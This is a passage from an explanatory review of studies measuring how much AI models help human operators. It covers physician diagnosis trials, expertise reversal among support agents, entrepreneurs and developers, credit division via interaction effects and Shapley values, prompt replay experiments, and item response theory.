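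That last figure is less reliable than the trial's other results because it comes from an exploratory comparison, with three runs on six cases. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, whereas the physicians wrote their own, and about a third of those given GPT-4 had used an LLM at most once before. The scoring also gave points for writing out the findings for and against each diagnosis. A model does this quickly and completely, but the physicians had an hour for up to six cases. Some of the 16-point gap may therefore reflect better prompting and more thorough written answers rather than better diagnosis. The trial does show that simply giving these physicians access to GPT-4 made little difference.

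Results depend on the task and on how the physician and the model work together. In a second GPT-4 trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians made treatment and testing decisions as information about each case emerged. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

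*From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial that changed the procedure instead. The clinician and a customised GPT system each assessed the case independently, and the system then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using traditional resources, which is clear augmentation. The AI alone scored 90%, but its difference from the clinicians working with it was not statistically significant, and the trial found no sign of synergy.

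### Why 46 dermatology physicians fell short of their assistant

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to count the two kinds of error. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 written dermatology questions. After each answer, they saw the answer from an assistant called CORA, along with passages from the guidelines and textbooks it cited, and could revise their own. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model that a clinic could host itself. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

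The published counts can be read the same way as the table of invented figures above. They imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so physicians would have done better by always copying its answer. If they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or CORA had it, they would have reached 94%. They fell short mainly because they relied on CORA too little, rejecting its correct answer 61 times when their own was wrong. They gave up a correct answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times.

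However, the two errors occurred at similar rates. Physicians rejected right advice in 36% of the cases where they needed it, and accepted wrong advice in 35% of the cases where they should have resisted it. They lost more through under-reliance only because CORA was right much more often than it was wrong. With a less accurate assistant, the same physicians might have lost more through over-reliance.

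The citations help explain both errors. When physicians thought that none of the cited passages supported CORA's answer, they adopted correct advice 34% of the time and resisted wrong advice 92% of the time. When they thought that at least one passage supported it, those figures were 77% and 35%. A passage about the right disease could apparently make a wrong answer look well founded. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because the figures for wrong advice come from 48 decisions and the researchers did not vary the citations experimentally. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering alone.

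A stronger model would have been harder for the physicians to improve on. GPT-5 scored 92.7% without retrieved passages on the larger set of questions from which the researchers drew theirs. A person improves on a model that accurate only if the share of its errors they correct is more than about 13 times the share of its right answers they spoil.

The unused 11 points between the physicians' 82.6% and the possible 94% show that the physicians knew things the machine did not. Combining opinions by a fixed rule can recover some of that knowledge. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and AI systems made different mistakes. Nobody in a mixed group has to decide when to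 trust the machine, so synergy is possible even where individuals who take the machine's advice don't achieve it, at least when each person forms an opinion independently.

Evidence about ordinary users with newer models is scarcer. In February 2026, researchers tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product from OpenAI, on 60 clinical scenarios. It underestimated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies, as reported in MedBound Times' *ChatGPT Health Missed Over Half of Medical Emergencies in AI Triage Test*. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people typically use the product, according to Pulse Today. The objection is partly fair, but real conversations lowered the score in the trial by Bean and colleagues. Only a trial with human participants could show whether conversation lowers newer models' scores less.

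### Inferring a model's ability from a team score

Very different models can produce the same team score. In the invented pair that scored 84%, the machine was 90% accurate alone and the person lowered the score. A pair with a 70% accurate machine would also score 84% if the person corrected 60% of the machine's errors and changed about 6% of its right answers to wrong ones. Without a model-alone arm, nobody can tell these two cases apart.

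A low team score is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks an ability. Someone who saw only the final answers in the trial by Bean and colleagues would have concluded that the models knew little about common illnesses. This mistake matters most when the score is meant to show that a model is safe, because the next operator may give the model the whole task.

The team score is the right measure for predicting what similar people will achieve with the same tool. A health service that wants to offer patients a chatbot should care more about the team score of 34.5% than the model's solo score of 94.9%, unless it can change how the conversation works.

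A person may be worth keeping even when the team scores below the model alone. Accuracy counts every error equally, but Vaccaro and colleagues note that people may be worth including if they prevent rare and very harmful errors. In the invented example, the person prevented four of the machine's errors and introduced ten new ones. Keeping the person would be worthwhile if the errors prevented were, on average, more than two and a half times as harmful as those introduced.

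## Do novices or experts gain more from AI help?

In most early workplace studies of generative AI, the least skilled workers gained the most from AI help, even though people who are good at a task also seem to be good at spotting a machine's mistakes. In some studies, the most skilled workers did slightly worse. Psychologists who study teaching documented a similar pattern long before LLMs and called it expertise reversal. Their explanation is specific enough to test, but it doesn't fit all the AI findings that show a similar pattern.

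### Why help can hinder an expert

Working memory holds what a person is currently thinking about and has room for only a few new items. Long-term memory is much larger and stores schemas, which are organised patterns of knowledge that a person can handle as a single item. A beginner in algebra sees 3(x + 2) = 18 as a string of symbols and has to search for a permitted move, while a student who has solved hundreds of these equations sees one familiar kind of problem.

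A worked example is a problem with every step of the solution written out. Beginners don't have to search for the solution, so they have some attention free to notice why each step follows from the last. Experienced students already know the steps, so reading them takes attention without helping them, and they may also have to reconcile the printed method with their own. Sweller, Ayres and colleagues (2003) reviewed the evidence in *The expertise reversal effect* and found that techniques that work very well with inexperienced learners can lose their advantage with more experienced ones, or even do harm.

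Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues pooled 60 such studies in 2025, with almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a summary for teachers, students with little prior knowledge learned more from high-support teaching than from low-support teaching (d = 0.505), while students with a lot of prior knowledge learned less (d = −0.428). Both effects are medium-sized (d is on the same scale as Hedges' g), and they nearly cancel out, so a trial with equal numbers of each kind of student would find an average effect close to zero.

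In this research, "expertise" means knowledge of a particular kind of task rather than professional standing, as Kalyuga explains in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*. A teenager who has mastered one type of equation is therefore an expert at it, while a senior programmer can be a novice in an unfamiliar codebase.

These studies also mostly measure learning. Students study with more or less support and then take a test without it. An uplift study usually scores people while they still have the help. Someone who copies a correct answer from a chatbot performs well but may learn nothing, so the same help could raise scores in an uplift study and lower them in a learning study.

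Anand and Idan (2026) ran one of the few LLM trials that resemble the educational research. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, 179 university students spent three days teaching themselves how language models work, using either the free version of ChatGPT or any resources except LLMs. The ChatGPT group averaged 0.56 on the final exam and the other group 0.48. Prior knowledge made no significant difference to the benefit (p = 0.2). In an exploratory analysis, the students who knew least gained no obvious advantage from ChatGPT, whereas expertise reversal would predict that they gained the most. Uneven dropout weakens the comparison, since 20 students left the group without LLMs and nine left the ChatGPT group.

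A chatbot may not be the kind of support the theory describes. A worked example shows a beginner what to look at next, but a beginner using a chatbot has to ask questions and may not know what to ask. In the same trial, novices given both ChatGPT and a roadmap of topics in a recommended order scored 0.45, compared with 0.38 for novices given ChatGPT alone. The difference was only weakly significant, but it was in the direction the theory predicts.

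### Four patterns that are easy to confuse

When novices and experts gain different amounts from a model, there are at least four possible reasons.

**Four patterns and the data that would identify them**

| Pattern | What happens | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Experts already score near the maximum, so help has little to add | Experts gain too on harder tasks, or on a score with no upper limit |
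| Substitution | The model supplies skill that novices lack and experts have | Novices with the model approach the model-alone score, and fall back when they lose access |
| True reversal | Help improves novices' results and worsens experts' | Experts with the model score below a control arm of similar experts, while novices score above theirs |
| Amplification | Experts gain more, because they ask better questions or make better use of the answers | The gap between experts and novices widens, and narrows again if novices get the experts' prompts |

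In a two-arm trial, a ceiling effect and substitution can both produce a large gain for novices and almost none for experts, but they lead to different predictions. If experts gained little because the test was too easy to show improvement, the model might help them a great deal with harder work. If they gained little because they already knew everything the model could provide, harder work would not change their gain much, but a better model might.

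Worse performance by experts who use a model is not enough to show a true reversal, because the model can also harm them by being wrong. The educational theory is about correct help that experts do not need. To test it, researchers would have to look only at cases where the model's answer was right and check whether experts still did worse with it than without it.

### The choice of scale can decide the answer

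In the invented figures used earlier, novices' success rate rose from 5% to 20% with the model, and experts' rose from 50% to 75%. Experts gained more in percentage points (25 versus 15), but novices gained more relative to where they started, since their success rate quadrupled while experts' rose by half.

**The same invented results on four scales**

| Scale | Novices | Experts | Who gains more? |
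|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points added | 15 | 25 | Experts |
| Success rate multiplied by | 4 | 1.5 | Novices |
| Odds of success multiplied by | 4.75 | 3 | Novices |
| Share of failures removed | 16% | 50% | Experts |

All four are correct, so a claim that AI "levels" or "widens" a skill gap means little unless it names the scale. The right scale depends on the decision. Someone who wants to know how many more attempts will succeed should use percentage points and multiply by the number of people in each group. If 90 novices and 10 experts made one attempt each, the model would add 13.5 successes among novices and 2.5 among experts, even though each expert gains more. The same choice arises in biology trials that recruit both students and experts.

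If AI help raises novices' success rate and lowers experts', novices gain more on every scale that ranks a higher success rate above a lower one. The choice of scale is also fairly unlikely to change the answer when one group gains a lot and the other gains almost nothing.

### Customer support workers

The best-known field study, *Generative AI at Work* by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), comes close to that last case. They followed 5,172 customer support agents for a large American software company, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat. Of these, 1,636 got a tool based on GPT-3 that suggested replies and linked to relevant documents. With the tool, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour, an increase of 0.30 from a base of 1.97. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by 30%. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality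 of their conversations fell slightly.

Managers chose who got the tool first, so access was not random. The researchers therefore compared the change in each agent's results with the change among agents who did not yet have the tool. A randomized pilot with about 50 agents gave similar productivity results, but the researchers had no records identifying its control group, so they compared the treated agents with all untreated agents.

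Much of the novices' gain came from the tool substituting for skill they lacked. The developers had trained it on past chats and given extra weight to those of top performers, so its suggestions largely reflected what the best agents already did. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. Less skilled agents also began to write more like skilled ones. But some of the gain was learning, because agents who had used the tool kept part of their improvement during outages, when it gave no suggestions.

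The best agents became slightly faster, but their quality fell slightly, so only the change in quality might be a true reversal. They also followed the tool's suggestions more often over time, even though doing so slightly lowered the quality of their work.

Most of the rollout took place between autumn 2020 and early 2021. The GPT-3 tool was trained to imitate top agents, so it gave those agents little help. A current model might provide product information that they lack. Of these results, the small gain for top agents is therefore probably the least likely to hold with current models.

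### Did Alibaba's best agents get worse?

A larger and properly randomized trial seems to show a true reversal. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 agents who handled complaints and refunds on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. For four weeks in January and February 2024, a random half could see suggestions from a tool based on Alibaba's Qwen models. The tool proposed a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, and agents could send, edit or ignore the text.

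The average effect on customer ratings was only 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The researchers divided the agents into fifths by their ratings in the previous month. Access to the tool raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest fifth, 0.19 in the next and 0.08 in the middle. It made no clear difference in the fourth group and lowered ratings by 0.28 points in the top fifth.

Regression to the mean could produce a similar pattern without any AI. Agents who had the lowest ratings last month were partly unlucky, so their ratings will tend to rise this month, while those of the highest-rated agents will tend to fall. The monthly averages are considerably noisy. An agent received about 33 ratings a month on average, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the monthly average would have a standard error of about 0.3 points.

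Comparing treated agents with control agents from the same fifth should remove this problem, because both would rebound equally, but the published numbers leave some doubt that it did. Among treated agents in the lowest fifth, average ratings rose by 0.80 points between the two months, and the estimated effect of the tool is 0.81. This implies that similar agents without the tool would have barely changed, when they should have rebounded. In the top fifth, treated agents' ratings fell by 0.16, but the estimated effect is −0.28, which implies that similar agents without the tool would have improved.

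The effects also look too large given how rarely agents used the suggestions. Top agents used one in only about 18% of their chats, so each use would have to lower the score by about 1.5 points on the five-point scale to bring their average down by 0.28. Ni and colleagues do estimate an effect of that size, but an optional message near the start of a chat seems unlikely to do that much damage.

The rate at which customers return with the same problem within three days is more convincing evidence, because the researchers did not use it to sort the agents. For the top fifth of agents, this rate was 0.9 percentage points higher when they had the tool. This could be a real loss, but it is small compared with a base rate of 38%.

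Even if the decline is real, the educational theory does not explain it well. If unnecessary suggestions were using up the best agents' attention, those agents should have slowed down at the start of the chat, where the suggestions appeared. They did not slow down significantly then, and they took no longer than the weakest agents to decide whether to use a suggestion. The delays came later, when they were spending more time in other customers' chats. Ni and colleagues conclude that the tool disrupted the way top agents handled several conversations at once. These top agents had also all been in the job for less than a year, so the trial provides little evidence about veterans.

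### Kenyan business owners

The clearest evidence of amplification comes from small businesses. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) randomly gave 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya either a standard business guide or a GPT-4-based AI mentor on WhatsApp. The mentor had no detectable effect on average. With it, businesses that were already doing well did roughly 15% to 20% better, and those doing badly did roughly 8% to 10% worse (the figures differ between versions of the paper).

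The two groups' results moved in opposite directions, so using a different scale would not change the conclusion. Regression to the mean would not explain the difference either, since it would have raised the weaker businesses' results and lowered the stronger ones'.

Differences in the work may explain why these results differ from those in customer support. An Alibaba agent could send a suggested reply with one click, and the company had already set what agents were allowed to offer. A shopkeeper has to choose the problem, decide whether the advice suits the shop, and carry it out with their own money. Shopkeepers who cannot recognise bad pricing advice lose more money from it. Skill at working with AI, which is different from skill at the job, may also matter. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer model that asked about the business before giving advice might help the weaker owners more.

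### Why did AI slow experienced developers down?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, ran the trial people most often cite for the claim that AI hinders experts. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models in early 2025.

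The outcome was the change in completion time,

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1,

adjusted for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. It came to +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%, so AI made the developers slower. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut it by 20%.

This is only half of an expertise reversal, because the trial had no novices and so cannot show that the same tools would have helped less experienced people on the same tasks. Within the trial, developers slowed down more on the tasks they knew best, and several reported that their experience made it difficult for AI to help. But Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups, and developers' expertise was one of 21 possible explanations they examined for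 the slowdown.

Some of the other explanations fit at least as well. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The projects averaged more than a million lines, and developers complained that the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge needed to work on them. This is a problem of unreliable help, whereas the theory of expertise reversal concerns help that is correct but unnecessary. Over-optimism also contributed. Developers could work without AI on any task, and they presumably kept using it because they thought it saved them time.

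The link with familiarity may also have a simpler explanation, which is that experts have less working time for the AI to save. Suppose that prompting the AI and checking its work takes a fixed time f, and that the AI saves a share r of the developer's own working time T. The task now takes f + (1 − r)T, so using AI is faster only if T is greater than f / r. With 30 minutes of overhead and a saving of one third, the break-even point is 90 minutes. A developer who knows the code well and needs 60 minutes alone would take 70 with AI, while one who is new to it and needs 180 minutes would take 150. The AI slows the expert even though it saves both developers the same share of their working time and does not interfere with their thinking.

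The fixed-cost and unreliability accounts both predict that better tools would remove the slowdown even if the developers stayed the same. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, when developers were starting to use coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for 47 new recruits (−15% to +9%). The returning developers were no less expert than before, so if AI did go from slowing them down to speeding them up, their expertise alone cannot have caused the slowdown.

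However, neither of the new estimates is clearly different from zero, and METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" about the size of any speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. The missing people and tasks are likely to be those for which AI helps most, so METR believes the true speedup was larger. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to correct for the missing people and tasks using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, and found a speedup of about 20%.

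The new recruits' result also fits poorly with the idea that AI helps least in large, mature projects. METR drew them from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, where AI should have helped more. Their estimated speedup was smaller than the returning developers', although the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

Developers' own reports now suggest much larger gains, but they are a poor substitute for a trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents put their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two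 questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes to the public code of OpenAI's Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models made these estimates, and people who contribute to a coding agent's own code are not typical developers, but output on that scale is hard to reconcile with a general rule that AI slows experts down.

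A direct test of expertise reversal in programming would give the same tasks to a project's long-standing developers and to equally skilled programmers who had never seen its code, and randomize AI access within both groups. If AI slowed the long-standing developers even on tasks where its code was correct, but sped up the newcomers, the result would count as expertise reversal. The test will be hard to run while developers are reluctant to work without AI, and a trial limited to willing volunteers would probably understate how much AI helps those who declined.

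## Can the credit be divided between operator and model?

In the invented study used earlier, novices without the model succeeded 5% of the time and experts with it succeeded 75% of the time. This 70-point gap can be divided between the model and expertise in two ways, depending on which is counted first.

**Two ways to divide the same 70 points**

| | Credit to the model | Credit to expertise |
|---|---|---|
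| Give a novice the model, then add expertise | 15 points (5% to 20%) | 55 points (20% to 75%) |
| Give a novice expertise, then add the model | 25 points (50% to 75%) | 45 points (5% to 50%) |

Both calculations are correct. They disagree because experts gain 10 points more from the model than novices do, which is the interaction. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, show how to separate it from the rest:

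70 = 15 (the model without expertise) + 45 (expertise without the model) + 10 (interaction).

The last 10 points appear only when the same person has both expertise and the model, and each calculation counts them toward whichever of the two is added second.

The interaction can be much larger than this. In data that VanderWeele and Knol use, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos only, 0.95% with smoking only and 4.5% with both. About two thirds of the 4.39-point increase is interaction, so there is no useful single answer to how much of it smoking caused. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an extreme example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two together attack a disease. Neither has any effect without the other, so the whole effect is interaction.

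### Splitting the interaction evenly

The usual way to get a single answer is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing what a group earns together. It averages each member's contribution over every order in which the members could join. Here there are only two orders, so the model gets (15 + 25) / 2 = 20 points and expertise gets (55 + 45) / 2 = 50. Each gets its separate effect plus half of the interaction.

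The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all of the following reasonable conditions for fairness, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* states formally. The shares add up to the total, and a member who never adds anything gets nothing. Relabelling the members doesn't change anyone's share, so two members who contribute equally get equal shares. If the group plays two games, a member's share of the combined winnings is the sum of their shares from each.

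Still, it is a convention for sharing the interaction, and people could reasonably choose another. For example, dividing the 10 points in proportion to the separate effects would give the model a total of 17.5 points and expertise 52.5. That rule breaks the condition about adding two games together, but this might not matter to a manager dividing a bonus.

The shares also depend on what "without expertise" means. So far it has meant a novice, but if it means nobody, the baseline is zero, and the results to compare are an expert alone (50%), the model alone (60%) and the two together (75%). The Shapley value then gives the model 42.5 of the 75 points (57%), compared with 20 of 70 (29%) when the baseline was a novice, even though the experts and the model are the same. Anyone claiming that a model "did 57% of the work" therefore needs to specify both what the operator was compared with and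 the rule used to divide the credit.

A bigger problem is that the Shapley value doesn't predict what will happen with another operator. Suppose a different model raises novices from 5% to 45% on another task, where experts score 75% with or without it. The model gets 40 points of credit if it is added first and none if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 20 and that of expertise is 50, the same as in the original table. But the original model helps experts most, while this one helps only novices. That difference matters to anyone deciding whether to give novices access.

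In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006) made a similar objection to dividing human traits between genes and environment. If two people build a wall by each laying bricks, the credit can be divided by counting each person's bricks, but if one lays bricks while the other mixes mortar, it would be absurd to divide it by comparing the volumes of brick and mortar. Geneticists had tried to avoid this problem by dividing a trait's variance (a measure of its spread) across a population, but Lewontin pointed out that the result depends on who is in the population.

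The same thing happens in the invented study. With equal numbers of novices and experts, the model accounts for about 14% of the variance in success rates between the four groups. With nine novices to every expert, it accounts for about 22%, even though the success rates haven't changed.

Lewontin proposed studying the norm of reaction instead, a table that lists the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. For AI uplift, the equivalent table would list success rates for each kind of operator, with and without each model. Results from only two kinds of operator are weak evidence about a third. Researchers can recruit more kinds, or estimate individual differences statistically, as *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) does for skill at working with AI.

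Credit can also mean a share in shaping the goals of the work, which is different from an effect on the result. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) traced who shaped the goals in 638 records of people working with language models. The models accounted for 11% to 26% of the goal-shaping, and for substantially more of the detailed requirements. These shares help describe how people and models work together, but they can't replace a control arm, because one suggestion might rescue a project while twenty others make no difference.

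### Running old prompts on a new model

Experiments can divide part of the credit between operator and model. When a company upgrades its model, users may get better results because the model is better or because they now write different prompts. Researchers can separate these effects by replay, which means running recorded prompts from each model's users on the other model.

Jahani, Manning and colleagues did this in two preregistered experiments, reported in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (*Information Systems Research*). They analysed nearly 37,000 prompts from 3,750 participants, each of whom wrote at least ten. They randomly assigned each participant to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden step in which GPT-4 rewrote the prompts, and didn't say which one the participant had. In the first experiment, from December 2023, people tried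 to reproduce a target image, and a program scored how closely their images matched it. In the second, from mid-2025, they designed a logo from a short brief, and an LLM scored the logos by comparing them in pairs.

If Q is the average quality of the images, the researchers divide the gain from the upgrade as follows:

- model effect = Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)
- prompting effect = Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)

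"Old prompts" were written by people using DALL-E 2, and "new prompts" by people using DALL-E 3 without the rewriting step.

**Gain over old prompts on the old model, from Jahani and colleagues**

| | Reproducing an image | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompts, new model | +0.0084 | +0.748 |
| New prompts, old model | +0.0020 | −0.0125 |
| New prompts, new model | +0.0164 | +0.8075 |

The two columns use different scores, so only comparisons within a column make sense. In the image task, the better model accounted for 51% of the gain and the changed prompts for 48% (the figures come from separate regressions, so they don't add up to 100%). In the logo task, the model accounted for about 93% and the prompts for 7%, and the prompts' effect was not clearly different from zero.

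The 48% probably arose because the image task rewarded detail. People with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer, with about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so they were probably adding description rather than padding. They also reused and refined their earlier prompts more. DALL-E 3 could turn the extra description into a closer match, whereas the same prompts gave no clear improvement on DALL-E 2.

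People also wrote longer prompts for logos, but many different logos can satisfy a brief, so an extra detail doesn't bring the result closer to a target. A better model can still draw a better logo from a short prompt.

This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments differed in other ways. The second took place 18 months later, when participants may already have known how to write for a good image generator. An LLM judged the logos, and it may have rewarded polish more than careful instructions. The researchers tried to check its scores against human ratings, but the raters often disagreed with one another. Two tasks are too few to show that having a fixed target caused the difference in results.

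"About half" is also a rough figure for the image task. The reported p-value of 0.024 for the prompting effect implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, which is between 6% and 90% of the total gain.

The split depends on whether the model or the prompts are added first, as it does in the invented table. Jahani and colleagues add the model first. Adding the new prompts first would credit them with 0.0020 of the 0.0164, or 12%, and leave 88% for the model. The Shapley value would give the prompts about 30%. In the logo task, the model and prompts interact little, so the model gets nearly all the credit in either order.

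For an upgrade, though, a good reason to prefer the researchers' order is that it follows the order of events. The company installs the new model, and then people adapt to it. The model effect estimates the gain on the first day, while people are still using their old prompts, and the prompting effect estimates what they gain by adapting. The reverse order tests whether DALL-E 2 users would have done better with the prompts that DALL-E 3 users wrote, and apparently they would not have.

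The model also shares credit for the prompting effect. Operators were randomly assigned to models, so the model caused the difference between the two groups' prompts. The whole gain is an effect of the upgrade, and part of it came through the prompts people wrote.

The hidden rewriting makes it harder to separate operator from model, because GPT-4 did some of the prompting that would otherwise count as the operator's work. In the image task, the rewriting removed 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3, apparently by adding details that people didn't want. It made no clear difference in the logo task. A product that rewrites prompts well could reduce the operator's measured share even if the operators didn't change.

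### Where replay breaks down

Replay was unusually clean in these experiments because the image generators had no memory of earlier prompts, and the researchers told participants so. In a conversation, the user's second message depends on the model's first answer. Suppose a patient tells an old chatbot about a sore leg, gets some advice on stretching and asks how long to stretch for. A newer chatbot might have asked whether the leg was swollen. If researchers replayed the stretching question to the newer chatbot, its question would go unanswered, and they wouldn't learn what the patient would have said.

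In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters, using an LLM to play the user. They selected cases where one model passed a test and another failed it when each had its own conversation. They then gave the failing model the user messages from the passing model's conversation, and 46% of the failures became passes. When they did the reverse, 54% of the passes became failures. Replaying user messages from a model's own earlier conversation changed only 3.6% of results. These percentages apply to cases chosen because the models disagreed, so they overstate how often replay would change a typical result. But the results show that recorded messages can favour the model that helped produce them.

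In a set of 200 cases, models passed 35.0% with replayed messages and 36.5% in live conversations, but such similar averages can hide differences in individual results.

Some researchers acknowledge this limit. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), which replays conversations after editing the model's earlier replies, notes that its results hold only for the recorded user messages. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) has one test with recorded conversations and another in which a simulated user responds to each reply. Simulated users solve the branching problem only if they behave like people, and the simulated patients in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues were a poor substitute for real people.

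Even a single prompt is written for a particular model. Someone who has learned that a model ignores long instructions will keep them short, and replaying those prompts on a better model will underestimate what that person could achieve with it after a week of practice. The bias can also run the other way if a prompt relies on something that only the better model can do.

Replay also covers only part of the operator's work. Jahani and colleagues scored every prompt, so participants' skill at choosing their best image didn't affect the results. In an uplift trial, researchers could run a newer model on the prompts that participants wrote for an older one, but they still wouldn't know whether those participants would have believed the better answers or managed to carry them out.

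### Which number to ask for

A share of credit is useful when people have to divide something after the work is finished, such as a bonus or a prize. The Shapley value is a sensible default if everyone agrees on the baseline.

Deciding who should have access to a model requires a simple effect, the model's effect for one kind of operator. In the original table, the Shapley value of 20 points is too high for novices (15) and too low for experts (25). An evaluator worried about novices should use the 15 points, together with the novices' success rates of 5% without the model and 20% with it.

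The interaction matters when someone has to choose between groups. Giving 100 licences to experts would produce 25 extra successes, while giving them to novices would produce 15, assuming one attempt per person. VanderWeele and Knol make the same argument about 100 doses of a drug, and warn that comparing ratios can lead to choosing the wrong group, as it would here.

The interaction also matters to an employer deciding whether to train staff, buy the model or do both. Training a novice to expert level adds 45 points without the model and 55 with it, so an employer who assessed each option on its own would underestimate the gain from doing both.

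## Is skill at working with AI different from skill at the task?

Two experts who are equally good at a task may perform very differently with a model, as the centaur chess results suggested. The invented study did not allow for this because it treated expertise as a single thing. If skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at the task, two uplift studies could recruit people with the same solo skill and still get different results. To test whether it is separate, researchers have to measure the same people with and without a model, and account for some questions being harder than others.

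### Ability minus difficulty

Suppose two people each answer three questions and get two right. If one of them had much harder questions, the equal scores hide a difference in ability. Item response theory deals with this by estimating people's abilities and questions' difficulties together, on one scale. In its simplest form,

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty))).

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance is 73% if their ability is one unit higher, 88% if two units higher, and 27% if one unit lower. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. The Elo formula uses the same curve, with an opponent in place of the question, and one unit equals about 174 Elo points.

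The computer estimates each question's difficulty and each person's ability from the pattern of answers. A question counts as hard if people who do well on other questions tend to get it wrong, and a person counts as able if they get hard questions right. When each person has answered only a few questions, the usual remedy is to pull every estimate towards the group average, so that someone who gets three out of three right isn't rated as exceptionally able.

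### Two abilities for each person

Riedl and Weidmann used this method to estimate two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. Their data come from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which turned 396 multiple-choice questions from a standard AI test into a study with human participants. The questions covered mathematics (228), physics (84) and moral judgement (84).

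Riedl and Weidmann analysed 11,008 answers from 667 online workers. The workers first answered three questions alone, then nine more with a chatbot chosen at random, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Both models date from 2024 and are weak by current standards. A random half of the workers also had to answer each of the nine questions alone before opening the chatbot. All workers earned ten cents per right answer, and none could paste the question into the chat.

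Writing logistic(x) for 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), their main equation is

- alone: P(right) = logistic(θᵢ − βⱼ)
- with AI: P(right) = logistic(κᵢ − (βⱼ + γⱼ))

Here θᵢ is person i's ability when working alone, and κᵢ is their ability with AI. βⱼ is the difficulty of question j for people working alone, and γⱼ is the change in that difficulty when they have a chatbot. The person's gain from AI is κᵢ − θᵢ.

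κ includes whatever the chatbot contributes, so even someone who copied every answer could have a high κ. Collaboration skill, as defined earlier, is only the part of κ that θ does not predict. To isolate it, Riedl and Weidmann fitted a larger equation that also uses each model's accuracy alone, which Chang and colleagues had measured by running both models 50 times on every question. Leaving out some smaller terms, it is

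log-odds of a right answer with AI = constant + b₁ × solo skill + b₀ × collaboration skill + b₂ × (the model's own log-odds on the question) − b₄ × (the question's difficulty for people).

### How closely are the two abilities related?

People working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points on average and Llama by 16. An earlier version of their paper put these gains at 29 and 23 points, so the estimates depend noticeably on the analysis.

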